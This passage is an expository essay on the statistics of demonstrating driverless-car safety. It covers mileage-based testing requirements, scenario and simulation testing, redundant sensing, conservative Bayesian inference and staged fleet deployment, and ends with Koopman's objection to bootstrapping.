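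*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0, so the required distance is 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. (Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial and use the binomial distribution, which gives the same answer at such low rates.) A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could drive the required 3.9 million injury-free miles in two months.

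The "95% confidence" in this calculation means that a car over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the car is under the limit. That probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call the two meanings "radically different", although people use either to make decisions.

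The general argument is older than driverless taxis. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems in civil aircraft. By the formula, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. The requirement is reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems, and even at this rate a given system has about a 0.1 chance of failing catastrophically at some point in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a service life of 30 years. But Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could demonstrate such a rate for complex software by testing, tracking how reliability improves, arguing from redundancy or following good engineering practice, and that combining these kinds of evidence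 helped, but not enough.

Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The two denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). How much a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

### A death during the test

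A developer can plan a test that allows for some deaths. The number of deaths expected from a car exactly at the limit is m = λ₀d. For such a car, the chance of at most one death is exp(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.74. Allowing one death therefore raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and allowing two raises it to about 578 million.

Before the test begins, the developer has to choose how many deaths to allow. Suppose it plans a test of 275 million miles with no deaths allowed, but one occurs and it extends the test to 435 million miles. A car exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass. It can complete the first 275 million miles without a death, which has a probability of 5%, or it can have one death in those miles and none in the next 160 million, which adds about 2.6%. Its chance of passing by luck is therefore about 7.6% rather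 than 5%. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, a failure beyond the planned number means the car has failed the test, and the developer has to start a new one, after modifying the car if the failure was severe enough. Sequential tests avoid this problem by fixing in advance the distances at which the assessor will accept or reject the car for each possible number of failures. They rarely shorten a test with no failures, but they let a developer continue after a failure without starting again.

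A good car can easily fail as well. One with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If the test allows one death in 435 million miles, its chance rises to 31%. To give a better car a fair chance of proving itself, the test has to be much longer, as Kalra and Paddock show for three kinds of event:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
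|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, with an 80% chance of success if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the car is only 5% better than human drivers, the test in the last row requires 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion. All these figures are based on a known, fixed human rate, although the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would lengthen the test further.

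A fleet of 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls this figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and fleets have grown. Waymo's fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it covers 275 million in about 16 months. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already deployment, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before deployment.

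Standards bodies have not insisted on these distances either. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars able to drive themselves in some conditions need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. The stopping formula would give a distance for such cars that is too long for anyone to drive.

### What the calculation assumes

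The formula depends on a stable operational profile. A taxi whose detector misses more pedestrians on wet nights becomes more dangerous when the service moves to a rainier city, so 275 million miles in a dry city would be weak evidence of safety there. In an open world, the mix of situations changes even if the service stays in the same city.

The software must stay the same as well. Few developers would leave it unchanged for 16 months, and a developer who discovers a dangerous fault can hardly leave it in place to protect a statistical test. Strictly, each fix restarts the count, unless the developer can justify carrying earlier miles over to the new version. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix could make the software worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except a long run without a failure. Zhao, Salako and their co-authors partly defend the assumption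 of a constant rate. If a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, prevents most accidents and does not itself change, the overall rate might stay roughly constant while the learned components change.

Another assumption is that failures are independent. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a single cause can produce several deaths. For example, a storm might cut power to traffic lights across a city, and dozens of taxis would reach junctions without working signals within the same hour. Suppose that deaths always came three at a time. At the human death rate, the fleet would average one disaster per 275 million miles instead of three separate deaths. It would have a 37% chance of completing that distance with no deaths, and the assessor would need about 824 million miles to bring that chance down to 5%.

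Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. Deaths are usually easy to notice, but lesser harms are harder. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries go unreported. If a company's own records had the same gap, it would have to drive a third farther without a recorded injury to support the same claim. Unfamiliar failures are especially easy to miss. If a cyclist swerves around a badly stopped taxi and falls, the fall may not appear in a log that records only impacts.

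In an email that Jones quotes, Strigini accepts that such assumptions are "normally wrong". He still finds the calculation useful because it shows how much a given record could support under the best possible conditions. Any claim beyond that based on mileage alone is too optimistic, whatever the real conditions were. But a company that has completed 275 million miles without a death still has to show that the assumptions held.

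### Miles and scenarios

Because the required distances are so long, the industry largely favours scenario-based testing, in which testers use a simulator, a test track or the road to set up situations they expect to be difficult. They start with a logical scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, with ranges for parameters such as the pedestrian's speed and the width of the gap. They then choose a value for each parameter to produce a concrete scenario they can run.

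Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this practice lacks a way of turning its results into a statement about risk. They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, θ, meaning the chance that the car fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. If testers divide the ODD into n logical scenarios, then

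θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

where Opᵢ is the share of real operation that falls in logical scenario i, and θᵢ is the chance that the car fails there. Mile-based testing estimates θ directly, since ordinary driving draws situations in their natural proportions. Scenario-based testing can estimate it too, but only if the testers know the shares and can correct for having picked difficult cases within each logical scenario.

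Coverage measures don't supply this information. A developer that has divided the ODD into 1,000 logical scenarios and passed one test in each has full coverage, but a car that fails half the time in a scenario has an even chance of passing a single test of it. Coverage also depends on how finely the testers divide each parameter, which is largely arbitrary. With speed bands of 10 miles per hour, they need far fewer tests for full coverage than with bands of 1. They have to assume that the car behaves similarly between the values they tried, but Betschinske and colleagues report that other researchers have shown this assumption of smoothness to be false in general. For example, a car that stops for the pedestrian at 20 and 30 miles per hour could fail at 26 because a small change in the image changes the detector's label.

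For the same reason, scenario-based testing has no accepted stopping rule. Betschinske and colleagues found no published thresholds for how much coverage is enough. Zhao and colleagues think the rule should be based on the residual risk assessors will accept, but this again requires a very large number of tests. If each mile of driving contains one scenario, matching the human death rate means no more than one fatal failure per 92 million scenarios. Showing this with scenarios drawn from the operational profile would take 275 million scenarios without a fatal failure, the same as the number of miles required.

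Testers also use scenarios to find and fix faults, but they may fix many rare ones and barely reduce the hazard, as in the imagined world with 100,000 types of surprise. In a study of large IBM software systems, Adams found many faults so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao and colleagues put these "5,000-year bugs" at over 60% of the total, but Littlewood and Strigini put them at about a third, so the exact share is doubtful. Fixing 100 of them prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. Littlewood and Strigini saw this effect in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because testers had found the frequent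 faults early and were left with the rare ones.

Rare bugs matter more in a large fleet, and a developer can't ignore them. If one taxi in constant use would encounter a particular bug about once in 5,000 years, a fleet of 5,000 would encounter it about once a year, and one such bug might kill somebody.

Either scenario-based or mile-based testing can remove more risk, depending on the fault. Zhao and colleagues compare them with a model in which the car has one fault, and testers who trigger it fix it perfectly. Suppose there are 100 logical scenarios and a budget of 10,000 tests. Scenario-based testing gives each logical scenario 100 tests, while mile-based testing draws its 10,000 situations at random from ordinary driving. If the fault lies in a scenario that makes up 0.1% of driving, and the car fails in 1% of its concrete versions, scenario-based testing has a 63% chance of finding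 the fault and mile-based testing has about a 10% chance. If the fault lies in a scenario that makes up 10% of driving, and the car fails in 0.1% of its concrete versions, the percentages are reversed, because scenario-based testing still runs only 100 tests in that scenario while mile-based testing runs about 1,000.

In this example, the threshold is a share of 1%, which is one divided by the number of logical scenarios. The comparison changes if testers can pick the concrete versions most likely to cause a failure. Their advantage then depends on how well they understand the car's weaknesses, and they may have no advantage in testing for hazards that nobody has imagined.

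### Simulated driving

Developers run most of the difficult scenarios in simulators, which are cheap and hurt nobody. To base a safety claim on the results, they must also infer the failure rate on the road from the failure rate in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between the simulated and real estimates into three parts: the random error in the simulated estimate, the random error in the real estimate, and the simulator's bias. More data will reduce the random errors, but the bias stays the same however long the simulation runs.

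They suggest certifying a simulator when its estimate is very likely to lie within a stated tolerance of the estimate from real driving. In their example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, or 2.25%. The chance that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points is 83%, short of the 95% the assessor wants. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises it only to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, the car has 58 near-misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios, or 2.9%, and the chance just exceeds 95%.

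The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtains a rate of 2.83%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points. This margin covers only the simulated rate. The check against real driving established agreement only to within two percentage points, so the real rate could differ from 2.83% by much more than 0.15 points.

Deaths are too rare to check a simulator by comparing its death rate with that of a small real sample. A sample of 500 real scenarios would almost certainly contain no deaths, so a simulator in which nobody ever dies would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues accept that a small real sample can lead an assessor to certify an inaccurate simulator, and that the simulated and real estimates may agree even though the car fails in different situations. They treat a failed comparison as good evidence that either the simulator or the sample is unrepresentative, but a passed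 one does not prove that the simulator is faithful. Proving that would also require evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well it was developed.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each test passed. The chance that the simulator omits something important, such as spray from a lorry's wheels, limits how confident anyone can be, however many simulated miles are run, just as an incomplete requirement does.

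### Ways of needing less data

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of shortening the road test and found none that could fully replace it. Most work by observing something more frequent than the failure of interest and using an assumption to connect the two. With the emergency brake, for example, only some false activations hurt anybody. If one in 100 does, the developer can test against a limit on false activations that is 100 times higher than the limit on injuries, and the required test distance falls by a factor of 100. But somebody has to justify the one-in-100 figure, and it may differ between cars that brake differently.

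Extreme value theory can be used to estimate the chance of a collision from near-misses. Engineers might record how close each encounter came to a collision, measured as the shortest time left before impact if both parties had kept their speed and direction. They then fit a curve to the encounters with less than one second left and extend it to zero, where a collision occurs. Among these encounters, a standard result gives the chance of falling more than y seconds below the one-second threshold as approximately (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, this becomes exp(−y/σ).

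Suppose a taxi has 200 such near-misses in a million miles, and σ is 0.1 seconds. With ξ = 0, one near-miss in about 22,000 would be a collision, which works out to one collision per 110 million miles. With ξ = 0.1, it would be one in 1,024, or one collision per 5 million miles. With ξ = −0.1, the tail ends at zero seconds, so the taxi never crashes. An estimate of ξ from 200 near-misses has a typical error of about 0.07, so a million miles of data would hardly distinguish these cases.

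The method can still work well. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which Åsljung and others applied it to ordinary driving. The studies used much less driving than the failure-free formula requires and obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, but the estimates depended heavily on the chosen measure of closeness. The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near-misses. This is plausible when a car brakes slightly late, but a car that fails to detect a cable across the road may hit it at full speed without ever having had a near-miss with one.

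Importance sampling changes the mix of conditions in a test and then corrects for the change. If wet nights make up 2% of real driving, the developer could make them 50% of the test, then count each failure on a wet night as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04 of a failure, and each failure at any other time as 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. If all the danger lies in wet nights, failures appear 25 times as often as in ordinary driving, but the estimated failure rate is half what it should be if the true share of wet nights is 4%. If an unknown hazard occurs mainly on dry afternoons, the test provides only about half as many chances to find it, and each failure counts almost double, so the estimate is less precise than one from the same amount of ordinary driving.

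Engineers often use importance sampling in simulation, where they control every parameter. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had used it to justify a shorter road test. A route has so many relevant properties that their joint distribution is hard to write down, and failures may have been common on a road for reasons unrelated to the road itself.

### Redundant channels

In theory, redundant design reduces the required test distance the most. Suppose the taxi detects obstacles through three separate channels, perhaps cameras, radar and laser scanners, and acts on whatever at least two of them report. If each channel fails in any given mile with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail in the same mile is 3p² − 2p³, or roughly 3p². For this to stay below 1.09 in 100 million, p must be no more than about 6 in 100,000. Testing a channel to that level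 takes about 50,000 failure-free miles, and all three can be tested on the same drives, so the required distance falls from 275 million miles by a factor of more than 5,000.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 allows arguments of this kind only if the channels have no failure modes in common. Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as heavy spray. With p at 6 in 100,000, the taxi would lose all three channels about once in 1.7 million miles, which is 55 times the limit. To meet the limit, each channel would need a lower failure rate, which would take 2.75 million failure-free miles to demonstrate. The three-channel argument would then reduce the required test mileage by a factor of 100, and that reduction would depend entirely on the 1% figure.

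Channels can also fail together without a shared fault, because some situations are difficult for all of them. Suppose 1% of miles are difficult, and each channel fails in 0.6% of those miles and never elsewhere. Each channel then fails in 6 miles out of 100,000 on average, just as before. Even if the channels fail independently within the difficult miles, two of them fail together about once in 930,000 miles. That is 100 times the rate calculated from their average failure rates. In an open world, an object missing from every channel's training data is likely to be difficult for all of them.

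Statistical models can allow for such dependence. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Berk and others, who derived requirements for individual sensors from a requirement on the whole perception system, using one model with independent errors and another with correlated ones. But a model with correlated errors needs the degree of correlation as an input. To show by driving alone that joint failures are rarer than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a developer would again need 275 million miles without one. Developers therefore have to support a claim of independence largely by analysing the design, for instance by checking whether the channels share training data, power supplies or the software that merges their outputs. This takes detailed knowledge of the system's internals, which an outside assessor may not have.

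## Combining earlier evidence with safe operation, and deploying in stages

Before sending a car onto public roads, a developer has simulation results, design analyses and perhaps proofs about some of the simpler software, and presumably believes that the car is fairly safe. The calculation that requires 275 million miles without a death uses none of this. Bayesian inference can, because the assessor starts with degrees of belief about the failure rate, based on the earlier evidence, and revises them as the miles accumulate.

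### Updating a failure rate

Suppose an assessor thinks that a taxi's death rate is either half or twice the human rate, with equal probability. The fleet then drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of this was 58% if the taxi's rate is half the human rate, and 11% if it is twice the human rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the taxi has the lower rate is now 0.58/(0.58 + 0.11), or 84%.

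A real failure rate could take any value, so the textbook method needs a prior distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate λ was before the test. After n miles with k deaths, the assessor multiplies the height of the curve at each λ by λᵏ(1 − λ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the relative chance of that record at that rate, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The assessor's confidence that the rate is below the limit is the area under the new curve for rates below the limit.

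Few assessors could justify a complete curve. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, note that even regulatory documents suggest picking one because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. This can introduce beliefs that the assessor never meant to state. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a taxi meets its target of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate, and chooses an exponential curve to match. On this curve, the probability of exceeding a given death rate falls by a factor of ten for each further 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that the rate is more than twice the target is 1%, the chance that it is more than three times the target is 0.1%, and the chance that the taxi is worse than a human driver is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The assessor had no view about how bad the taxi might be if it missed the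 target, but choosing this curve commits them to near certainty, before the taxi has driven a mile, that it is no more dangerous than a human driver.

A record with no deaths contains so little information that the conclusion depends heavily on the curve chosen as the prior. With plenty of data, a poor choice would hardly matter.

A prior that looks neutral may not be cautious either. A uniform prior spreads the probability evenly over every death rate from zero to one per mile, and requires almost the same number of miles as the classical calculation. It puts hardly any probability on cars just over the limit, which are the hardest to detect. It looks very pessimistic because it implies an even chance that the car kills somebody at least every other mile, but a short drive rules out cars that dangerous. An assessor who has only 10% confidence that the car meets the engineering target, and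 makes no assumption about the remaining 90%, would need 476 million miles.

### The worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, instead of choosing a single prior curve. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give after the test.

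Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to driverless cars in their 2020 paper on operational testing. Their assessor believes, with probability a, that the death rate is at most ε, the engineers' target. The assessor takes no view on how a is spread over the rates up to ε, or how the remaining 1 − a is spread over the rates above it. Zhao and colleagues ask how confident the assessor can be, after n miles without a death, that the rate is no higher than some limit b, which is larger than ε.

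To find the worst prior, consider how each car would explain the clean record. Among the cars that meet the target, one exactly at ε is the least likely to complete n miles without a death, so a clean record supports it least. The worst prior therefore puts all of a there. Among the unacceptable cars, one barely over b is the most likely to complete the distance by luck, so the worst prior puts all of 1 − a there. Bayes' theorem then gives

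confidence = a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula is easier to use as odds. The assessor starts with odds of a to 1 − a in favour of the car, and n miles without a death multiply them by about exp((b − ε)n). Zhao and colleagues take b as the human death rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and ε as a hundredth of it, so every 100 million miles without a death roughly triple the odds. An assessor with a = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1 and needs about 69 million miles to reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. An assessor with a = 0.5 starts at 1 to 1 and needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical requirement.

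The result also means that an assessor who has stated a belief only about ε can never become confident in a limit below ε, however much clean driving they observe, because one prior consistent with that belief puts the good cars exactly at ε. Limits just above ε require a lot of driving. For b = 2ε, an assessor with a = 0.9 needs about 6.9 billion miles, and for limits within about a third of the target, CBI requires more driving than the classical calculation.

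### What could justify the starting confidence

In this example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the driving required by about 204 million miles. The assessor must then justify being 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and that justification has to replace the evidence those miles would have provided.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as an emergency stop. If the subsystem contains no learned component, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor could then take the fraction of similar systems, verified to a similar standard, that proved free of safety faults after long use, and reduce it somewhat to allow for weaknesses in the historical data. Simulated driving without a failure would raise the figure again.

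Verified systems have sometimes had serious faults. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. The taxi's safety subsystem is also harder to verify than the examples suggest. Braking for a fixed obstacle is simple in principle, but a taxi in traffic can get into danger in ways that are difficult to detect and that braking alone won't resolve. The developer also can't assume that the subsystem will be as effective on a second car as it was on the first, because the second car may get into different kinds of danger.

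Formal expert elicitation is a more disciplined way to set the value of *a*. Interviewers might describe several possible outcomes to experts, ask how surprised they would be by each, and convert the answers into probabilities. The American nuclear risk study NUREG-1150 used formal elicitation for quantities that lacked enough experimental data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends such methods for *a*, but adds that the evidence need not determine a unique correct value. If several values are defensible, the assessor should show how much the conclusion depends on them. For example, a value of 0.7 requires about 194 million miles, but an assessor who could defend any value from 0.5 to 0.9 would have to report a range of 69 to 273 million miles.

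There is also no settled method for combining the different kinds of evidence that support the value of a. Popov (2026) lists inference from a mixture of real driving, proving-ground tests and simulation as work in progress. At present, a is a judgment that an assessor can examine and dispute. CBI's main advantage is that it states this judgment as a single number instead of leaving it implicit in the shape of a curve.

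### When a failure occurs

A single death changes the calculation much more than one might expect. It also brings in another belief that Zhao and colleagues' assessor states at the start, that no car can have a death rate below some floor l, because even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting on a highway. Zhao and colleagues set l at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

The floor makes no difference if there are no deaths, but it matters a great deal after one. The worst prior then moves all the good cars from ε down to the floor, l. A death involving such a car would be almost incredible, so it is the strongest possible evidence that the car is not one of the good ones. The odds that the car is good are now 9 × l to b × exp(−bn). They reach 19 to 1 after about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 69 million if nobody had died. A classical test planned to allow one death would have required 435 million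 miles. If the assessor could justify a floor of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the CBI requirement would fall to about 920 million miles.

Salako and Muhammad show that the details of the failure can matter even more. They consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the taxi's driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). Many operating records contain only the number of failures, not their types.

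In the first scenario, the monitor makes no mistakes. The assessor has 90% prior confidence in a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per decision and wants 95% confidence in a higher limit. Because there are no failures to classify, the required number of decisions is the same whether or not the records include failure types. For a limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, it is again about 69 million.

In the second scenario, the monitor reaches the required confidence and then fails once. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many more correct decisions would restore it. The answer depends on whether the records give the type of failure and on what the assessor believes about the floor:

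| | Records omit the type | Records give the type |
|---|---|---|
| **Floor on the total failure rate only** | Confidence recovers | Confidence falls to zero and never recovers |
| **A floor on each type of failure** | Confidence recovers | Confidence recovers, sometimes much more slowly |

Confidence can vanish if, for example, the failure was a false alarm. The assessor believed that the monitor's total failure rate could not be below some small number, but had no evidence that a good monitor must sometimes give false alarms. Under one prior that fits these beliefs, good monitors never give false alarms, and all their rare failures are misses. A good monitor then had zero chance of producing the observed failure, so Bayes' theorem reduces the probability that the monitor is good to zero, and no later run of correct decisions can raise it.

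If the record shows only that "a failure" occurred, the same prior does not lead to this result, because the failure might have been a miss, which a good monitor could have produced. The assessor therefore concludes that confidence can recover. This conclusion is more favourable than the full record would allow, even though the assessor used the worst prior for the information available. CBI guarantees a cautious answer only for the statistical model and evidence it uses, and this model treats both types of failure as one.

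A developer need not scrap a monitor after its first false alarm. Confidence falls to zero because the prior assumes that good monitors can't make one kind of error, which few engineers would believe. Salako and Muhammad propose looking for evidence against that assumption. For instance, researchers who tested 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets found persistent errors, and such results can support a small floor for each type of failure. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type, confidence always recovers eventually. After a clean run of about 900 billion decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't. After a clean run of 69 million, the same formulas give a difference of only about 5%. Knowing the type therefore matters most when the assessor has no floor for each type or is making an extremely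 ambitious claim.

If the failure types are unavailable, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination and report the lowest. Two failures, for example, might both have been false alarms, both misses, or one of each. This restores the guarantee but can produce a very pessimistic figure, so recording the types is usually better. That can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on how they model the other road users. Salako and Muhammad do not allow for errors in these labels. They also give failure rates per decision and do not convert them into injuries or deaths per mile.

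They also test the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. If the assessor doubts this at all, worst-case confidence rises at first but starts to fall after a long enough run without failures. This is because a longer run makes it more plausible that the monitor has been in a long stretch of easy conditions, which provide no evidence of how it performs in difficult ones.

### Predicting only the next stretch

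All these calculations concern a failure rate, which applies to any amount of driving. A company deciding whether to put another 50 taxis on the road next month needs to know only about the driving it is planning. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini therefore predict the chance of completing a limited amount of future operation without a mishap. In their method, which they call confidence bootstrapping, the company operates for that long, updates its confidence and, if nothing went wrong, extends the prediction.

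In their simplest model, the assessor has some confidence P that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap. If there are such faults, the assessor makes no assumption about how often they cause one. Let q be the unknown chance of a mishap on each trip. After T trips without a mishap, the chance of completing another F without one is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+F)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

and the cautious assessor uses the value of q that makes this as small as possible. A fault that causes a mishap on every tenth trip would already have shown itself, and a fault that causes one every billion trips probably won't appear in the next stretch either. The worst fault lies in between, being rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and common enough to appear soon.

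The worst case depends only on P and on the ratio of future trips to past ones. With P = 0.92, the assessor can be 95% confident that the system will safely complete five times as many trips as it already has. Bishop and colleagues call this number of future trips the confidence horizon. With P = 0.82, the horizon equals the number of past trips, and with P = 0.5 it is only a fifth of that number. To predict 100 times the past operation at 95% confidence, an assessor needs a P of about 0.95 to begin with, so the past safe operation adds almost no confidence to such long predictions.

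### A deployment schedule

The paper's clearest schedule is for a vehicle in a restricted setting, such as a self-driving truck in an open mine. The operator runs five trucks in a pilot for 24 months, then adds 10 new trucks a month. Production ends after 16 years, and each truck retires at age 25. The assessor starts with P = 0.92 and wants 95% confidence of no mishaps, so the horizon is always five times the amount of past operation.

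After 24 months without a mishap, the five trucks have completed 120 truck-months, and the horizon is 600 truck-months. A fleet of five would take 10 years to complete those, but once production starts and the fleet grows by 10 trucks a month, it would take only about 10 months. The horizon then lengthens because the larger fleet also accumulates evidence faster. Six months into production, the fleet has completed about 330 truck-months, and the horizon is about 13 months, even with continued growth.

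The operator can treat the horizon as the time available to notice a problem, stop production and investigate. If 10 months is too short, it can expand more slowly, which reduces the risk to the whole fleet and lengthens the horizon. In the paper's alternative schedule, the operator adds three trucks a month for the first year and then 10 a month, and once production starts the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. At every decision, the worst-case chance of a mishap before the horizon is 5%. These risks do not add up without limit from stage to stage, because the assessor's 92% confidence that there are no dangerous faults limits the risk over the trucks' entire life to 8%. If no mishaps occur, the horizon eventually extends past the retirement of the last truck.

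Once a fleet has been growing steadily for some time, the pilot adds little to total operation, which then grows with the square of the time since production began. If the horizon is k times past operation, it lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the time already passed. With k = 5, a year without a mishap supports about another year and a half. If the manufacturer doubles the production rate after five years, the horizon falls from 7.2 years to 5.8.

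Taxis on public streets are a harder case. Nobody would have much confidence that such complex software contains no dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues start instead with 80% confidence that the accident rate is no more than about one per 100 million kilometres, which they describe as near the human average. A rate that low is practically zero over a short test, so the same method works as an approximation. The company wants 90% confidence in each stretch of operation, which gives a horizon of three times the past operation. It runs one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. It has then completed 13 car-months, so it can keep the nine cars running for another 39 car-months, or a little over four months.

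The approximation holds for about the first 100 car-months, at 10,000 kilometres per car-month. Beyond that, the small accident rate of a good car starts to matter, and the company needs further evidence to support a lower rate. The method also treats any mishap as a total loss of confidence, which is reasonable early on because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be very alarming. But a large fleet of acceptably safe taxis will eventually have accidents. After a very large amount of driving, the company can use ordinary statistics to estimate the accident rate directly, as is possible for Waymo's injury crashes. Bishop and colleagues leave the period in between, when a fleet has had one or two mishaps, for future work.

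Companies also expand into new places, where part of the earlier record may still apply. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) adapts CBI to this kind of move. In its example, adverse conditions make up 14% of scenarios in the old domain and 9% in the new one, and the assessor is 90% confident that the system will be no less safe after the move. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, confidence in the required failure rate is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises it to about 90%, the equivalent of some 120 extra scenarios in the new one. So each old scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new one, even though the new domain is easier. (Carrying evidence over to changed software raises similar problems.)

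Regulators already license driverless cars in stages, although not by calculating horizons. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, California had authorised 30 operators to test with a safety driver by June 2025, but only six to test without one. Companies had to report their test mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, but not the mileage of cars in commercial deployment. Reported miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving its cars from testing to deployment. Anyone calculating a horizon from the department's figures would have missed the largest fleet's commercial mileage just as that fleet was growing.

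### Koopman's objection

Koopman thinks this approach puts the public at undue risk. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk, he criticises using an initial period of mishap-free testing to argue that further testing is safe enough. He finds the same problem in the phased deployments that companies use to justify releasing updates. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he also rejects "probably perfect" arguments, a description that fits Bishop and colleagues' argument, which uses the probability that a system has no faults. He concludes that testing a car on public roads without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

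The taxi schedule shows why the objection is serious. In the last stage, nine cars drive about 390,000 kilometres, and the company accepts up to a 10% chance of a mishap. At the accident rate the example uses for human drivers, the chance over the same distance would be about 0.4%. The 10% is a worst case, and the real risk may be much lower, but the people sharing the street with these cars have not agreed to a limit 25 times the risk from human drivers.

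The first month is worse because the horizon is a multiple of past operation, which is zero before the first trip. The assessor's prior belief is the only basis for confidence in that month. If the assessor is 80% confident in the car, the worst-case chance of a mishap is about 20%. A trained safety driver can greatly reduce this risk if the driver stays alert. But if the driver prevents mishaps that the car would have caused, the clean record no longer shows that the car can operate safely alone. The developer would have to count the interventions and work out which ones prevented an accident.

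Relying on a test that responds only to mishaps is also uncomfortable, because the company learns that a car is dangerous when it hurts somebody. Deploying in stages then limits how many more people the car hurts, which is valuable, but it doesn't protect the first victim.

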